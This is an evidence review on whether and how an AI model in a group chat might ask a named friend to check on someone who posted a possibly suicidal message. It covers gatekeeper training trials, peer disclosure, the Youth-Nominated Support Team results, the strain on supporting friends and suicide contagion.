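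Wyman's team also surveyed pupils and found that those who had attempted suicide were less inclined to talk to adults about distress. According to the slides, 36 per cent of them thought their family would want them to talk to an adult, compared with 53 per cent of pupils who had made no attempt. For friends, the figures were 35 and 45 per cent. So the pupils in most danger may be the least likely to approach a trained teacher. If a pupil wrongly believes that their friends wouldn't want them to seek help, a friend can correct this by saying so.

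Some studies involve students, who are more like Maya's peers. Resident advisers in American halls of residence are usually students who look after other students. Chen, Qu and colleagues cite a study by Tompkins and Witt in which training made these advisers more knowledgeable and confident but did not change their behaviour in the short term.

*Systematic review and narrative synthesis of suicide prevention in high-schools and universities* describes a 2013 study by Mitchell and colleagues, who taught QPR to students and followed them for three to six months. The students' knowledge rose by 1.46 standard deviations, one of the largest gains in this literature. Their referrals to campus mental health services rose by 0.12 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The study had no control group, and such studies tend to overstate a course's benefits, so the result on referrals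 is more telling.

Other studies do report more helping. In one cited by Chen, Qu and colleagues, nearly 500 students and university staff took a 90-minute course and did more to help over the next three months. Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder (2022), in *Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program*, trained 150 staff and 200 pupils in 12 German schools, and the trained staff then had more conversations with pupils in need.

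Given these mixed results, an average near Liu and colleagues' 0.16 is believable. Training probably gets some people to act who otherwise wouldn't, but far fewer than one would expect from the figures for confidence and intention.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

The Dutch study directly tested whether more confident trainees were more likely to act. Three months after the course, 913 people answered a survey. About 40 per cent had talked to a young person with suicidal thoughts since the training, and 27 per cent had helped one find support. Neither their knowledge nor their confidence at the end of the course predicted whether they would do either.

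Knowledge and confidence at follow-up were weakly related to having helped. Von Spreckelsen and colleagues suggest that people may gain confidence when such a conversation goes well. If so, a friend may be confident because she has done this before, and her experience would be a better reason to ask her than her confidence.

People who had taken further training since the course also had about 1.8 times the odds of having talked to someone and about 1.6 times the odds of having helped with a referral. The extra training may have led them to help more, or knowing someone at risk may have led them to seek more training, as when a person learns that their brother is suicidal and signs up for another course.

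Informal gatekeepers were more likely than professionals to have had a conversation. The researchers think that many informal gatekeepers took the course because they were already worried about a particular person, while professionals often train without a specific person in mind. Only around 90 informal gatekeepers answered the follow-up, and almost nine in ten of all those who finished the course did not. An independent study would also be welcome, since 113 runs the course and employs several of the researchers.

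Liu and colleagues' review includes some randomised trials of people with a personal tie to someone at risk. One showed a suicide prevention video of about 25 minutes to people in weekly contact with an American veteran, most of them spouses or partners. Others trained families of people with mental disorders in South Korea, and people in contact with suicidal men in Germany. These participants are more comparable to Priya than teachers are, but they had time to learn before anyone asked them to help, whereas Priya will have to rely on what she already knows if the assistant asks her at 1:05 a.m.

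### What trained people meet in the conversation

The Dutch trainees also described their conversations in their own words. Of the 239 who did so, 87 per cent were professionals, so the accounts are less informative about friends. Most thought they had used the skills well. About three in ten mentioned asking directly about suicide, and about a third had gone on to ask for more detail about thoughts, plans or behaviour.

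Thirteen per cent met resistance, often over who else should know. One trainee told a pupil that her parents would have to be informed, which she absolutely didn't want. When the trainee let her choose between them and her doctor, she chose the doctor. If Maya refuses to let Priya ring anyone, Priya could likewise ask which person Maya would mind least. That would give Maya some control while still involving someone else.

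Some trainees found real conversations much more intense than those in the course, especially when a young person had already attempted suicide. A few struggled with their own emotions or with feeling responsible for what happened next. Others persuaded someone to accept help, then found that little was available. Eight per cent mentioned problems such as long waiting lists. Gatekeeper training can't fix this shortage, which also limits what a check-in request can achieve. Even if Priya does everything right, Maya may have to wait three months for an appointment.

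### Whether fewer people become suicidal

Even a course that changed behaviour might not reduce suicide attempts. The gatekeeper has to notice the right person, that person has to answer honestly and accept a referral, and the help they reach has to work. The effect can shrink at each step. In the Chinese trial, for example, even trained teachers referred only one in five of the pupils they had identified. The researchers collected no data on pupils' suicidal behaviour.

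The main trial that did measure it is SEYLE, short for Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe. Wasserman, Hoven and colleagues (2015), in *School-based suicide prevention programmes*, reported its results in The Lancet. The trial included 11,110 pupils, typically about 15 years old, from 168 schools in ten countries of the European Union. The researchers randomly assigned each school to one of four conditions:

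- **QPR for staff.** Teachers and other adults at the school learned to recognise pupils at risk and encourage them to seek professional help. *Suicide prevention program on suicidal behaviors and mental wellbeing*, a later review, describes the training as a two-hour interactive lecture followed by an hour of role-play.
- **Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM).** Pupils themselves attended interactive lectures, role-plays and workshops, and took home a 32-page booklet.
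- **Screening.** Professionals looked for pupils at high risk and referred them to treatment.
- **Control.** Pupils saw only educational posters in their classrooms.

After twelve months, 14 pupils (0.70 per cent) in the YAM schools reported a new suicide attempt, compared with 34 (1.51 per cent) in the control schools. That is about one fewer for every 120 pupils over the year. New cases of severe suicidal ideation were also rarer with YAM, at 15 pupils (0.75 per cent) compared with 31 (1.37 per cent). No pupil in the trial died by suicide.

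The schools where staff had learned QPR showed no significant reduction in suicide attempts compared with the control schools. This is the most direct evidence available on whether QPR protects the people around a gatekeeper, but attempts were rare in every condition, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. YAM had a significant result and QPR did not, but showing that YAM is better would take a direct comparison between the two.

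The National Elf Service, a British website that reviews mental health research, judged SEYLE good evidence for teaching pupils directly but wanted to see whether others could replicate it. There is little other evidence on QPR. When WSIPP reviewed the course for Washington State in 2020, it based its results on a single randomised study of European schools.

Beyond schools, the evidence is thinner. *Suicide first aid guidelines for Sri Lanka* mentions studies of gatekeeper training in the Norwegian Army and the US Air Force that reported lower suicide rates. But the Air Force combined its training with other measures, so its lower rate can't be attributed to the training alone. Military commanders can also order everyone to attend training and send a struggling member to a doctor, which a group of six friends can't do. The same guidelines mention a trial in a remote First Nations community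 in Canada, where, as in the American school trial, training had little effect on what people did.

Researchers have not found much sign of harm, but few have looked closely. Chen, Qu and colleagues observed no adverse events in either group of teachers. NREPP's *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, an entry in an American register of prevention programmes, lists no known adverse effects of QPR, but this information came from the course's own developer. Neither source covers how people felt about being approached by a gatekeeper, including people who were never suicidal.

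SEYLE's gatekeepers were teachers and other school staff, so its result for QPR doesn't show what a trained friend could do for Maya. YAM is more relevant because it taught young people themselves. NNED's *School-Based Suicide Prevention Programs* (2015), a summary of the trial, describes how pupils learned to spot signs of mental ill-health in themselves and their friends, and to manage difficult emotions. They may then have looked after each other, but they may equally have coped better on their own or sought help sooner, and the trial's results on attempts can't separate these explanations. In Bockhoff and colleagues' German study, pupils who attended workshops did not seek help more often afterwards, which is slight evidence against the idea that YAM pupils simply went to an adult sooner.

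## What untrained friends do and whether it helps

Maya's friends have probably never taken a gatekeeper course, but people in distress often confide in friends like them. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024) reviews earlier studies of adolescents who had told someone about self-injury or suicidal thoughts. Between 69 and 80 per cent had told a peer, while about 27 per cent had told a parent and 10 per cent a mental health professional.

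The researchers also questioned 100 patients aged 12 to 17 in an American crisis unit. Among those who had told someone about suicidal thoughts, 54 per cent had told a peer and 26 per cent a parent. For suicide attempts, 37 per cent had told a peer and 54 per cent a parent. A parent or guardian has to be there when a child enters the unit, so many parents would have known about an attempt by then, while suicidal thoughts are easier to hide from them.

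Brausch and colleagues, however, cite a review that found parents to be the main confidants for suicidal ideation, with friends second. They also cite a study of American high-school students in which those who wanted help were two to five times as likely to tell an adult as a peer. So a friend may often hear about suicidal thoughts from someone who isn't asking for help, as Maya's friends did.

Some untrained young people may also have experience supporting a suicidal friend. The Mental Elf, the National Elf Service's blog, covers a survey of young people who helped to develop #chatsafe, Orygen's campaign on talking safely about suicide online. In that group, 85.5 per cent had supported a friend with suicidal ideation, though they were far from typical, since 78.6 per cent had had such thoughts themselves.

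All of these figures come from young people. If Maya and her friends are in their thirties, the proportions may be quite different.

### What follows when someone tells a friend

The most detailed study of what happens next concerns non-suicidal self-injury. In *What happens when you tell someone you self-injure*, Hasking, Rees and colleagues (2015) surveyed 2,637 Australian pupils aged 12 to 18, then followed up one and two years later. At the start, 526 pupils had a history of self-injury, and 308 of them had told someone. The first confidant named was a peer in 68 per cent of cases.

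In their summary, they link disclosure in general with more help-seeking, better coping and less suicidality. But the detailed results are less favourable, particularly for telling peers.

Pupils who had told a peer were more likely to have sought help by the end of the study than those who had told an adult. However, the difference was specifically in help from friends, so it is not evidence that friends refer people to professionals. The result also comes from only 36 pupils.

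The result on suicidality is also weaker than the summary suggests. Whether pupils had told anyone was unrelated to suicidal ideation at any of the three surveys. But pupils who had told an adult became much more confident in the first year that they could cope with their problems without ending their lives, while the confidence of those who had told a peer didn't change. Self-injury became less severe only among those who had told an adult.

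Pupils who had told a peer also felt less supported by their friends at each later survey, while those who had told an adult felt more supported after a year. Hasking and colleagues suggest that friends may have reacted badly or withdrawn. But pupils who told peers reported more support from friends on average than those who told adults, so their scores may have fallen just because they started higher. The change also looks small. Among all pupils who had told somebody, average support from friends fell from 21.4 to 20.7 points over two years, while individual scores typically differed from the average by more than five points.

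The researchers also worried that disclosure might encourage self-injury in others. Among pupils with no friends who self-injured at the start, those who had disclosed their own self-injury were more likely to report having such friends later. This was equally true of pupils who had told adults, so it can't be attributed to telling peers. Friends may have responded by admitting that they already self-injured, or pupils may have made such friends in group therapy. The survey can't distinguish these explanations from imitation.

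The pupils chose whom to tell, so those who told a parent may have had a better relationship at home, which could have helped them whether or not they disclosed anything. Some who named a friend first had probably also told an adult. Only 21 per cent of the pupils the researchers approached had a parent's consent to take part, so the sample may leave out many of the families in which disclosure goes worst.

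Brausch and colleagues also found that adolescents who had told a peer about a suicide attempt scored lower for self-acceptance than those who had told someone else but not a peer (2.4 compared with 3.5, on a scale from 1 to 6). The first group may have had a bad experience with their peers, or people who think badly of themselves may be more likely to turn to a peer for reassurance. The groups had only 13 and 27 adolescents, and the study questioned each of them once, so it can't show whether the low self-acceptance came before or after telling a peer.

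This evidence gives Maya's friends a reason to involve someone with more experience if she agrees, especially if they are teenagers. It doesn't give them a reason to leave her alone, because none of these comparisons shows that a distressed person does worse when a friend responds than when nobody does.

### What the friend says

The friend's reaction probably matters a great deal, and the survey by Hasking and colleagues recorded whom the pupils had told but not what those people said or did afterwards. Brausch and colleagues also recorded only who was told, so neither study can show how often an untrained friend makes a mistake.

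Priya might make the mistake of suggesting that Maya is just tired, promising to keep the whole thing secret, or talking for an hour without ever mentioning suicide. She might also argue with Maya's sentence, as almost anyone who loved Maya would want to. It's fine to tell Maya that her friends want her around, but if Priya spends the call trying to prove her wrong, Maya may decide that it's easier to agree and hang up.

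Research on parents suggests how minimising feels to the distressed person. Brausch and colleagues cite studies in which parents at first took self-harm for attention-seeking and later regretted not acting sooner. Adolescents often saw their parents' reactions as either dismissive or excessive. In a study of adolescents in hospital after a suicide attempt, 62.5 per cent had tried to talk to their parents beforehand and felt that nobody had listened. A friend could make the same mistakes, though these studies don't show how often friends do.

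In a study by Berger and colleagues that Brausch and colleagues cite, only 12 per cent of the peers who had learned of a friend's self-harm suggested telling an adult. The others may have helped in different ways, and a few may have known that an adult was already involved. Still, if most friends don't suggest telling an adult, asking a friend to check on someone won't reliably lead to professional help.

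A request for secrecy is hard to handle because the distressed person often has good reasons for it. According to research reviewed by Brausch and colleagues, adolescents fear that a confidant will tell their parents or that they'll be hospitalized. When professionals inform parents without consent, young people may be less willing to confide in professionals again. So Maya may stop talking if Priya refuses to promise anything, but Priya would have to break a promise of complete secrecy if Maya were in immediate danger. It would be more honest for Priya to promise that she won't tell the rest of the group, and that she'll tell Maya first if she has to call somebody.

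### Whether asking about suicide does harm

Priya may also avoid the word "suicide" because she fears putting the idea into Maya's head. The standard view in suicide prevention is that asking directly about suicide doesn't do this, and both QPR and the Dutch Just-Ask course teach people to ask.

Researchers who work with suicidal adolescents routinely ask such questions, with precautions. In the crisis unit, Brausch and colleagues had each patient rate their distress and their urge to self-harm before and after answering detailed questions about suicide. If either had risen, the research team told the unit's clinicians. Patients answered in a private room with a researcher beside them. A friend on the phone can't provide the same protection, but she can also check how Maya feels before they hang up, and avoid ending the call on the hardest question.

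The fear is also less relevant here because Maya has already written something that sounds like a suicidal thought. Priya would be asking what she meant, not introducing the subject. The question is riskier socially when the assistant has raised a false alarm. Someone who made a dark joke and then fell asleep might be embarrassed or annoyed to find a friend asking whether she wants to die, but that is a different harm from making her suicidal.

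### Support from people the patient chose

The closest test of organised support from people who know the patient is the Youth-Nominated Support Team (YST). The psychologist Cheryl King and her colleagues developed it for adolescents in psychiatric hospitals who had recently attempted or seriously considered suicide. Each adolescent named the people they wanted to support them after they left hospital.

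In the first version, the adolescent could include one peer. King and colleagues tested it with 289 adolescents in *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)* (2006) and found no overall effect on suicidal ideation or attempts. Girls who received the programme reported a larger fall in suicidal ideation than other girls, but only when the researchers limited the analysis to participants who had been treated. This kind of analysis can make a programme look more effective than it is, because the people who stick with it may be the ones who would have improved anyway.

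The second version allowed only adults as supporters and ran for three months instead of six. According to CrimeSolutions' *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II (YST-II)*, a profile on a US Department of Justice website, adolescents chose an average of 3.4 adults each from their family, school or community. A mental health professional then spent about an hour teaching the adults about the adolescent's difficulties and treatment, the warning signs of suicide, emergency services and ways to communicate with a teenager.

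After that, the adults were supposed to contact the adolescent every week. They talked about what the adolescent had been doing, listened to their worries, helped with problems and encouraged them to continue treatment. Programme staff phoned the adults weekly to support them. The staff had at least three years' experience with adolescents and families, and had completed 12 hours of training and passed an exam on the programme.

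The trial randomly assigned 223 adolescents to YST on top of their usual treatment and 225 to usual treatment alone. King, Klaus and colleagues reported disappointing first results in *Youth-Nominated Support Team–Version II for Suicidal Adolescents* (2009). Among adolescents who had attempted suicide more than once, suicidal ideation fell faster with YST during the first six weeks, but the advantage didn't last. The programme had no effect on suicide attempts. Adolescents without multiple attempts who received YST functioned slightly better in daily life at three and twelve months, and the researchers found no negative effects.

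A decade later, King, Arango and colleagues followed up the same trial in *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents* (2019). They searched national death records for all 448 participants, 11 to 14 years after their admission to hospital. Thirteen people in the usual-treatment group had died, compared with two in the YST group. The death rate was 6.6 times as high without the programme (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 29).

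Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019), a review by an American philanthropic organisation, breaks down the deaths by cause:

| Cause of death | YST plus usual treatment (223 people) | Usual treatment only (225 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 1 | 3 |
| Drug-related | 0 | 9 |
| Traffic accident | 0 | 1 |
| Homicide | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 13 |

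Most of the difference comes from drug-related deaths. The difference in confirmed suicides was not statistically significant, and could hardly have been with only four in total. Drug use before the trial doesn't explain the result, because the YST group had reported more of it.

A possible explanation is that the adults kept the adolescents in treatment. According to CrimeSolutions, the YST group attended an average of 26.2 psychotherapy sessions in the first year, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The YST group was also twice as likely to receive outpatient treatment for drugs or alcohol (12.1 per cent against 6.0 per cent). That would fit with fewer drug-related deaths years later, though the trial can't show that the extra treatment prevented any deaths.

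There is good reason to be sceptical, however. The difference amounts to about one death fewer for every 20 adolescents, which is a very large benefit for three months of support that had no lasting effect on suicidal thoughts. King and colleagues had not planned to measure mortality when they designed the trial, and Arnold Ventures warns that the result may be a false positive from a study with many outcomes. SPRC's *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality* also describes the number of deaths as too small for firm conclusions. But CrimeSolutions raised the programme's rating from "No Effects" to "Promising" after the follow-up.

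The benefit of YST is harder to see when its trials are pooled with others. *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm* (Mughal, Young and colleagues, 2025) combined 24 randomised trials of treatments for adolescents, including both versions of YST. Six people died in the treatment groups and 15 in the comparison groups, and the pooled difference was not significant. If the review counted the same deaths as King and colleagues, 13 of those 15 came from the second YST trial, and the other 23 trials had four deaths in the treatment groups and two in the comparison groups. Many of those trials followed people only briefly, so they could easily have missed a benefit that takes years to appear, but they don't provide the replication that the YST result needs.

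Mughal and colleagues did find fewer suicide attempts with treatment. In the six trials that reported attempts separately, 5.3 per cent of treated adolescents attempted suicide, compared with 11.0 per cent of the others. All six tested individual therapy with a family component, so this supports helping Maya get treatment and perhaps involving people close to her. It offers little evidence about what those people could achieve without a therapist.

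### How much carries over to a check-in request

YST differs from a check-in request in almost every respect that might explain its benefits, if it had any. The adolescents chose their supporters, whereas an assistant would have to guess whom to ask. The supporters were adults who knew about the diagnosis and treatment plan, had an hour of teaching, and could discuss problems with a professional every week. Priya would get a message at 1:05 a.m. and have to manage on her own. YST also began after hospital care rather than as an emergency response, so professionals already knew about the adolescents, whereas possibly nobody outside the chat knows about Maya.

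Priya could copy the ordinary part of the programme. She doesn't need a qualification to ask what Maya has been doing, listen to her worries or remind her about an appointment. She could also do it again the following week, when the alarm has passed and the rest of the group has moved on. The YST trial gives some reason to think repeated contact matters, so an assistant that asks for a single phone call may be asking for too little. Whether it should also send reminders is a separate question, since Maya may not want an assistant to arrange her friendships.

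The teaching is harder to replace, but an assistant could include a few lines of guidance in its request. For Priya, it might write: "Ring if you can. Ask her directly whether she's thinking about suicide, and listen before you try to fix anything. Don't promise to keep it secret if she's in danger. If she might act on it now, call emergency services and stay on the line with her if you safely can." This would at least address several likely mistakes before Priya makes them.

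Priya would read guidance like this just before she needs it, so she wouldn't have months to forget it, as she might after a course. But she wouldn't have practised, and reading that she should ask about suicide may not make it any easier to say the words to Maya. A long list of instructions could also delay the call or convince her that she isn't qualified to make it.

The closest research on short guidance is about #chatsafe, a set of guidelines that Orygen first published in 2018 and later turned into posts for a social media campaign. Young people were among those who decided what the guidelines should contain. In *Can a social media intervention improve online communication about suicide?*, participants said after the campaign that they would be more likely to contact someone directly if they thought that person was at risk. They still said so four weeks later, but the study had no control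 group.

A later pilot tested #chatsafe with young people who had been exposed to a suicide or a suicide attempt. Orygen's *Social media* (2023) reported that participants felt more capable of helping someone who might be suicidal. However, the study itself, *Acceptability and Potential Impact of the #chatsafe Suicide Postvention Response*, found that their confidence rose more than their intention to respond, and that this intention fell for a third of them. Some may have realised that responding is harder than they had thought, or that it isn't always their job. If an assistant asks a friend to check in on someone, guidance that makes the friend more careful could likewise make her less willing to ring.

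Orygen has since run a randomised trial. According to ANZCTR's *Testing the impact of the #chatsafe social media intervention* (2022), an entry in the Australian and New Zealand register of clinical trials, 908 people aged 16 to 25 took part. One group received three #chatsafe posts a week for eight weeks, and the other received posts about sexual health. The main outcome was how safely participants communicated about suicide online, based on their own questionnaire answers. The researchers also asked about confidence and willingness to intervene.

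The control group makes this a much better test than the earlier studies. But participants had eight weeks to absorb 24 posts, and only one of the four topics was how to respond to someone who may be suicidal. Even a clear improvement on the questionnaires wouldn't show that a friend who reads four sentences in the middle of the night will make the call, or handle it well.

#chatsafe is already easy for an assistant to use. Orygen's *A world-first program tackling youth suicide* counts more than 600,000 downloads of its resources and notes that Meta includes them in its Help Centre in several languages. An assistant could link to them for a friend who wants to read more, but Priya shouldn't have to open a guide before she rings Maya.

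A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to receive a bare request, the same request with a few lines of guidance, or a gatekeeper course some months earlier, and then have each volunteer phone an actor playing Maya. Independent raters could judge whether the volunteer asked about suicide, listened and tried to involve someone else. They should also record how long each volunteer took to call, because even well-worded guidance would be of little use if it delayed the call.

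## What supporting a distressed friend costs the friend

Suppose Priya rings Maya and they talk until three in the morning. Maya is safe for the night, but Priya still has to get up for work, and for the next few weeks she may check her phone whenever Maya goes quiet. Research on friends in Priya's position is mostly about teenagers who supported someone for months, and nobody seems to have studied friends whom an AI system asked to help.

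### What supporters describe

Bilello, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Friendship and self-harm*, interviewed nine women aged 18 to 20, all psychology students at a British university, who had supported a friend who self-harmed during adolescence. Each participant arranged cards describing thoughts, feelings and events along a timeline of the friend's self-harm, then discussed the timeline with a researcher.

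Most supporters had known their friend was unhappy but had not expected self-harm, in some cases even after the friend had hinted at it. When they found out, they were shocked, and several felt ashamed or guilty. One asked, "Being his best friend, why didn't I realize?" Some were angry, mostly at the situation rather than at the friend. Later they felt drained and worried that the next time would be worse.

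Several participants said they had become more like a therapist than a friend. They thought an adult ought to know, but telling one felt like a betrayal. They seldom got support themselves. One thought it would have helped if the teacher she told had asked how she was coping. Another found the experience less draining because her friends shared it and she could talk to her mother.

Three participants' friendships ended, though not always because of the self-harm. The same three had considered or engaged in self-harm themselves, but the interviews did not establish whether the two were connected.

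The study can't show how common any of this is, because it included only nine students, who took part for course credit. Most of their friends had since recovered, which probably made it easier for the students to volunteer and to remember the experience favorably. The study also left out any students who had self-harmed themselves and chose to discuss that instead, so it may be missing some of the helpers who fared worst.

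*Young Australian Women's Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm* (Wang, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 27 women aged 18 to 24 who had self-harmed, more than half of whom still did. One had stayed up late on her phone trying to persuade a partner not to self-harm, and her sleep and mental health suffered. Another had relied on friends who were struggling too and lacked both the knowledge and the capacity to support her. The researchers had not planned to ask about peer support, and only nine participants had direct experience of it, so many of the others were describing what they imagined or would have liked.

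Friends can feel burdened before anyone asks them for anything. In *A qualitative exploration of young people's mental health needs*, Klinner, Glozier and colleagues (2023) spoke to 42 pupils aged 14 and 15 in drought-affected parts of New South Wales. Responsibility for their friends weighed on the pupils, even when they only intended to help. One parent called their efforts "the blind leading the blind". The pupils often had nobody to pass the responsibility on to, since many school counsellors came one day a week and had waiting lists.

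Harnett, Ashton-James and colleagues (2025) wrote in *I know what to say now* that "very little is known" about the experience of people who give support. They surveyed health students about a year after the students had taken Accidental Counsellor, a five-hour course from the crisis service Lifeline Australia. The course teaches people to recognise distress, respond to it and refer the person to help. Of the 65 students who answered, 85 per cent had since recognised at least one person in a mental health crisis. None reported that supporting others had harmed them, but the survey did not ask about harm.

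Twelve of the students wanted the course to be compulsory. Harnett and colleagues were more cautious because of an earlier study of 22 rural Australian adolescents who had supported a peer through a traumatic event. Those who carried sole responsibility tended to develop mental health problems, while those who shared it went back to normal life. The study can't prove that sharing protected the others, because people with nobody to share the responsibility may have been at greater risk anyway. But its findings are the best available reason to worry about a request that makes one friend responsible.

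### How common the strain is

*Adolescent Young Carers Who Provide Help and Support to Friends* (Brolin, Hanson and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest survey, which covered 7,146 adolescents aged 15 to 17 in six European countries. Of these, 655 looked after, helped or supported a friend with a health condition, most often a mental health problem, and another 466 supported both a friend and a relative. "Friend" here includes partners, colleagues and neighbours.

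| | Supported nobody | Supported a relative only | Supported a friend only | Supported both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a mental health problem of their own | 13.7% | 27.0% | 33.8% | 56.2% |
| Felt stressed because of caring | – | 62.0% | 66.7% | 76.8% |
| Felt they couldn't cope because of caring | – | 37.3% | 45.1% | 51.7% |
| Had considered hurting themselves because of caring | – | 10.2% | 11.5% | 26.6% |
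| Felt good about helping | – | 93.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| Received formal support as a carer | – | 32.4% | 25.1% | 38.3% |

The figures for stress, coping and feeling good count anyone who felt that way at least occasionally, so they include many people with mild strain. On a scale of negative effects, 15 per cent of those who supported only a friend scored high enough to cause concern, compared with 33 per cent of those who supported both a friend and a relative. An assistant that sees only a group chat cannot tell which members are also supporting a relative, so its check-in request could go to someone in the second group.

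In one survey, adolescents who supported a friend were about two and a half times as likely to report a mental health problem as those who supported nobody. The survey questioned everyone only once, so we can't tell from it whether helping caused the difference. People who have been depressed may be more likely to befriend others with depression, or to notice when a friend needs help. Some friends also share a bad school or a bereavement.

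The answers about stress are somewhat better evidence that caring caused the stress, because the respondents themselves blamed it. They could be wrong, but it would be odd to dismiss all their answers. The sampling is also weak, because in the United Kingdom Brolin and colleagues recruited mainly through organisations that support young carers, which probably reached people with unusually heavy responsibilities.

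### Whether suicidal behaviour spreads between friends

A more serious worry is that a friend who supports someone suicidal may become suicidal too. Researchers often call this contagion. Friends of suicidal people do report more suicidal thoughts and behaviour than others, but this could also be because people choose friends who resemble them, which researchers call selection.

Mueller and Abrutyn (2015), in *Suicidal Disclosures among Friends*, tried to separate these explanations using a large American survey, the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent to Adult Health. They compared adolescents who knew that a friend had attempted suicide with others whose friend had attempted it without telling them. If selection explained everything, the two groups should have looked similar a year later. Instead, those who knew reported more emotional distress and were more likely to be suicidal,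 even after Mueller and Abrutyn adjusted for many other differences. According to a summary by The Society Pages, a sociology website, a friend's undisclosed attempts had no such effect.

This comparison isn't an experiment, so the result could reflect whom people choose to tell. A person who has attempted suicide might tell the friend who seems most likely to understand, perhaps because that friend has had similar thoughts. *Gender-specific Pathways of Peer Influence on Adolescent Suicidal Behaviors* discusses an analysis of the same survey that included only adolescents with no suicidal behaviour at the start. It rates that analysis as probably the most compelling evidence on the subject, but concludes that even this design could not rule out such selection.

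*Direct Socialization of Suicide Risk in Adolescent Friendships* (Long, Walter and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found less sign of contagion. It followed 93 pairs of close friends, aged almost 16 on average, for six months. Both friends reported their own suicidal thoughts and behaviour, so the study didn't rely on what one believed about the other. The friends' levels of risk were already similar at the start, with a correlation of 0.52, but across the whole sample one friend's risk did not predict a later change in the other's.

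The one exception was among adolescents who had self-injured in the past year, whose suicide risk at three months predicted a rise in their friend's risk at six months. That result comes from a small subgroup, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. The lack of an effect in the whole sample isn't conclusive either, because 93 pairs are too few to rule out a modest influence and many participants missed at least one survey.

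In *Peer-friendship Networks and Self-harm among Adolescents from Inner-city Schools*, Crudgington, Blakey and colleagues (2025) asked 2,203 London pupils, aged twelve and a half on average, to name their friends and report their own self-harm. Pupils whose friends had self-harmed had higher odds of having done so themselves, and the link was no stronger for girls than for boys. The study surveyed pupils only once, so it can't show who started first or what caused the link.

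In more than half of the interviews for *People in my life just play different roles*, young adults who had self-harmed as adolescents said that friends had played a harmful part in how it began or continued. Most often, these friends were self-harming or otherwise self-destructive themselves. Being influenced by a friend's behavior is different from supporting a friend through a crisis, and people looking back for a cause may overestimate that influence.

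Crudgington and colleagues also found lower odds of self-harm among pupils whose friends were closely connected to each other, and higher odds among isolated pupils. So even if contagion is real, keeping Maya's friends away from her would be a poor remedy, because it would isolate her and perhaps them.

Most of this research is about adolescents, but Mueller, Abrutyn and Stockton (2015), in *Can social ties be harmful?*, found a similar association in young adults. Those with a friend or relative who had attempted suicide were more likely to report suicidal thoughts or attempts themselves, in both the short and the long run. Selection could still explain this association.

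In Maya's group, the contagion studies apply more to what Priya may hear on the phone than to the request. All five friends have already read Maya's message, which doesn't mention an attempt. If Maya tells Priya about an earlier attempt, Priya will know about a friend's attempt, as the more distressed adolescents in Mueller and Abrutyn's study did. She should have someone to talk to about it.

If Maya died, her friends would suffer whether or not an assistant had asked for help. Bilello and colleagues summarise research that found strong and persistent distress among adolescents bereaved by a peer's suicide, though some came to accept the loss over time by supporting one another. A failed check-in could plausibly make Priya's guilt worse, because the chat would still contain a request naming her.

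### What a request adds to a burden friends may already carry

Priya might have worried about Maya all night even if the assistant hadn't asked her to check in. The request changes her situation in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

Asking one friend by name to check on a distressed participant makes her responsible. She is more likely to act, but also more likely to feel alone with the outcome. The interviews with rural adolescents support this concern, but they were about long periods of support, so applying them to one phone call is an inference.

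The assistant's request also arrives without warning. Some of the students Bilello and colleagues interviewed gradually learned what to say to their friend. Priya would have to start at once, even if she were ill, drunk or looking after a baby. No study here measured the effect of surprise, so this too is inference.

A request can be hard to refuse, especially in front of others. The closest real case is in *A Path to Inclusiveness*, a study of school support groups for pupils having difficulties with their peers. One girl was surprised when the school asked her to help a classmate who felt lonely. She felt responsible for the classmate but was tired of always being the one who helped, and she doubted that anyone had excluded the classmate. Saying so made her feel like a bad person. The school nurse saw that she needed a break, and after some time apart the two girls became friends again.

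That girl could tell a nurse in confidence that she'd had enough. Priya would have to write "I can't tonight" in the group chat, where Maya, who has just said that everyone would be better off without her, could read it. Few people would feel free to refuse under those conditions. Nobody has tested this with an assistant, but it is plausible even without an experiment.

There is more direct evidence that the request may also reach someone who is struggling herself. The friends in Long and colleagues' study resembled each other in suicide risk. Among the European adolescents who supported nobody, 13.7 per cent had a mental health problem. If each of Maya's five friends had only that chance of a problem, a message to all five would reach at least one person with a problem about 52 per cent of the time. At the rate for adolescents who supported a friend, the figure would be 87 per cent. Both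 calculations assume that the friends' problems are independent, which they probably aren't, but they show how often an assistant would ask for help from someone who might need it too.

### Why friends may want to be asked

Friends may still want to be told. Several students in the British interviews regretted not having noticed sooner, and one thought things would have gone much better if she had known how rejected her friend felt. A request at 1:05 a.m. could spare Priya that regret. Letting her sleep would not protect her much if she learned in the morning that an assistant had detected Maya's distress and told nobody.

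Helping can also do the helper good. In the European survey, 81 per cent of those who supported only a friend felt at least occasionally that caring had made them better able to cope with problems. Some of the British students felt closer to their friends afterwards, and most thought they had become better at supporting others. One woman in Wang and colleagues' study, who worked at a service for people in distress, said that teaching visitors ways to manage their emotions helped her manage her own.

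These benefits can occur alongside serious strain. More than nine in ten of the adolescents who supported only a friend felt good about helping, but about a quarter said that life at least occasionally didn't seem worth living because of caring. So willingness to help is weak evidence that someone can help safely. The rural Australian pupils felt weighed down by their friends' problems and were extremely keen to learn how to help, which suggests that many wanted a more manageable role.

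### How to limit the burden

Priya has to be free to decline. Ideally the assistant would ask her privately, with a message such as "Could you ring Maya now? If not, just write 'pass' and I'll ask someone else. You don't need to give a reason." If it can only write to the whole group, it could treat silence as a no and ask the next friend without comment. Making it easy to refuse may delay help for Maya, but otherwise Priya may agree to a call she can't handle, or ignore the message because she doesn't know how to say no.

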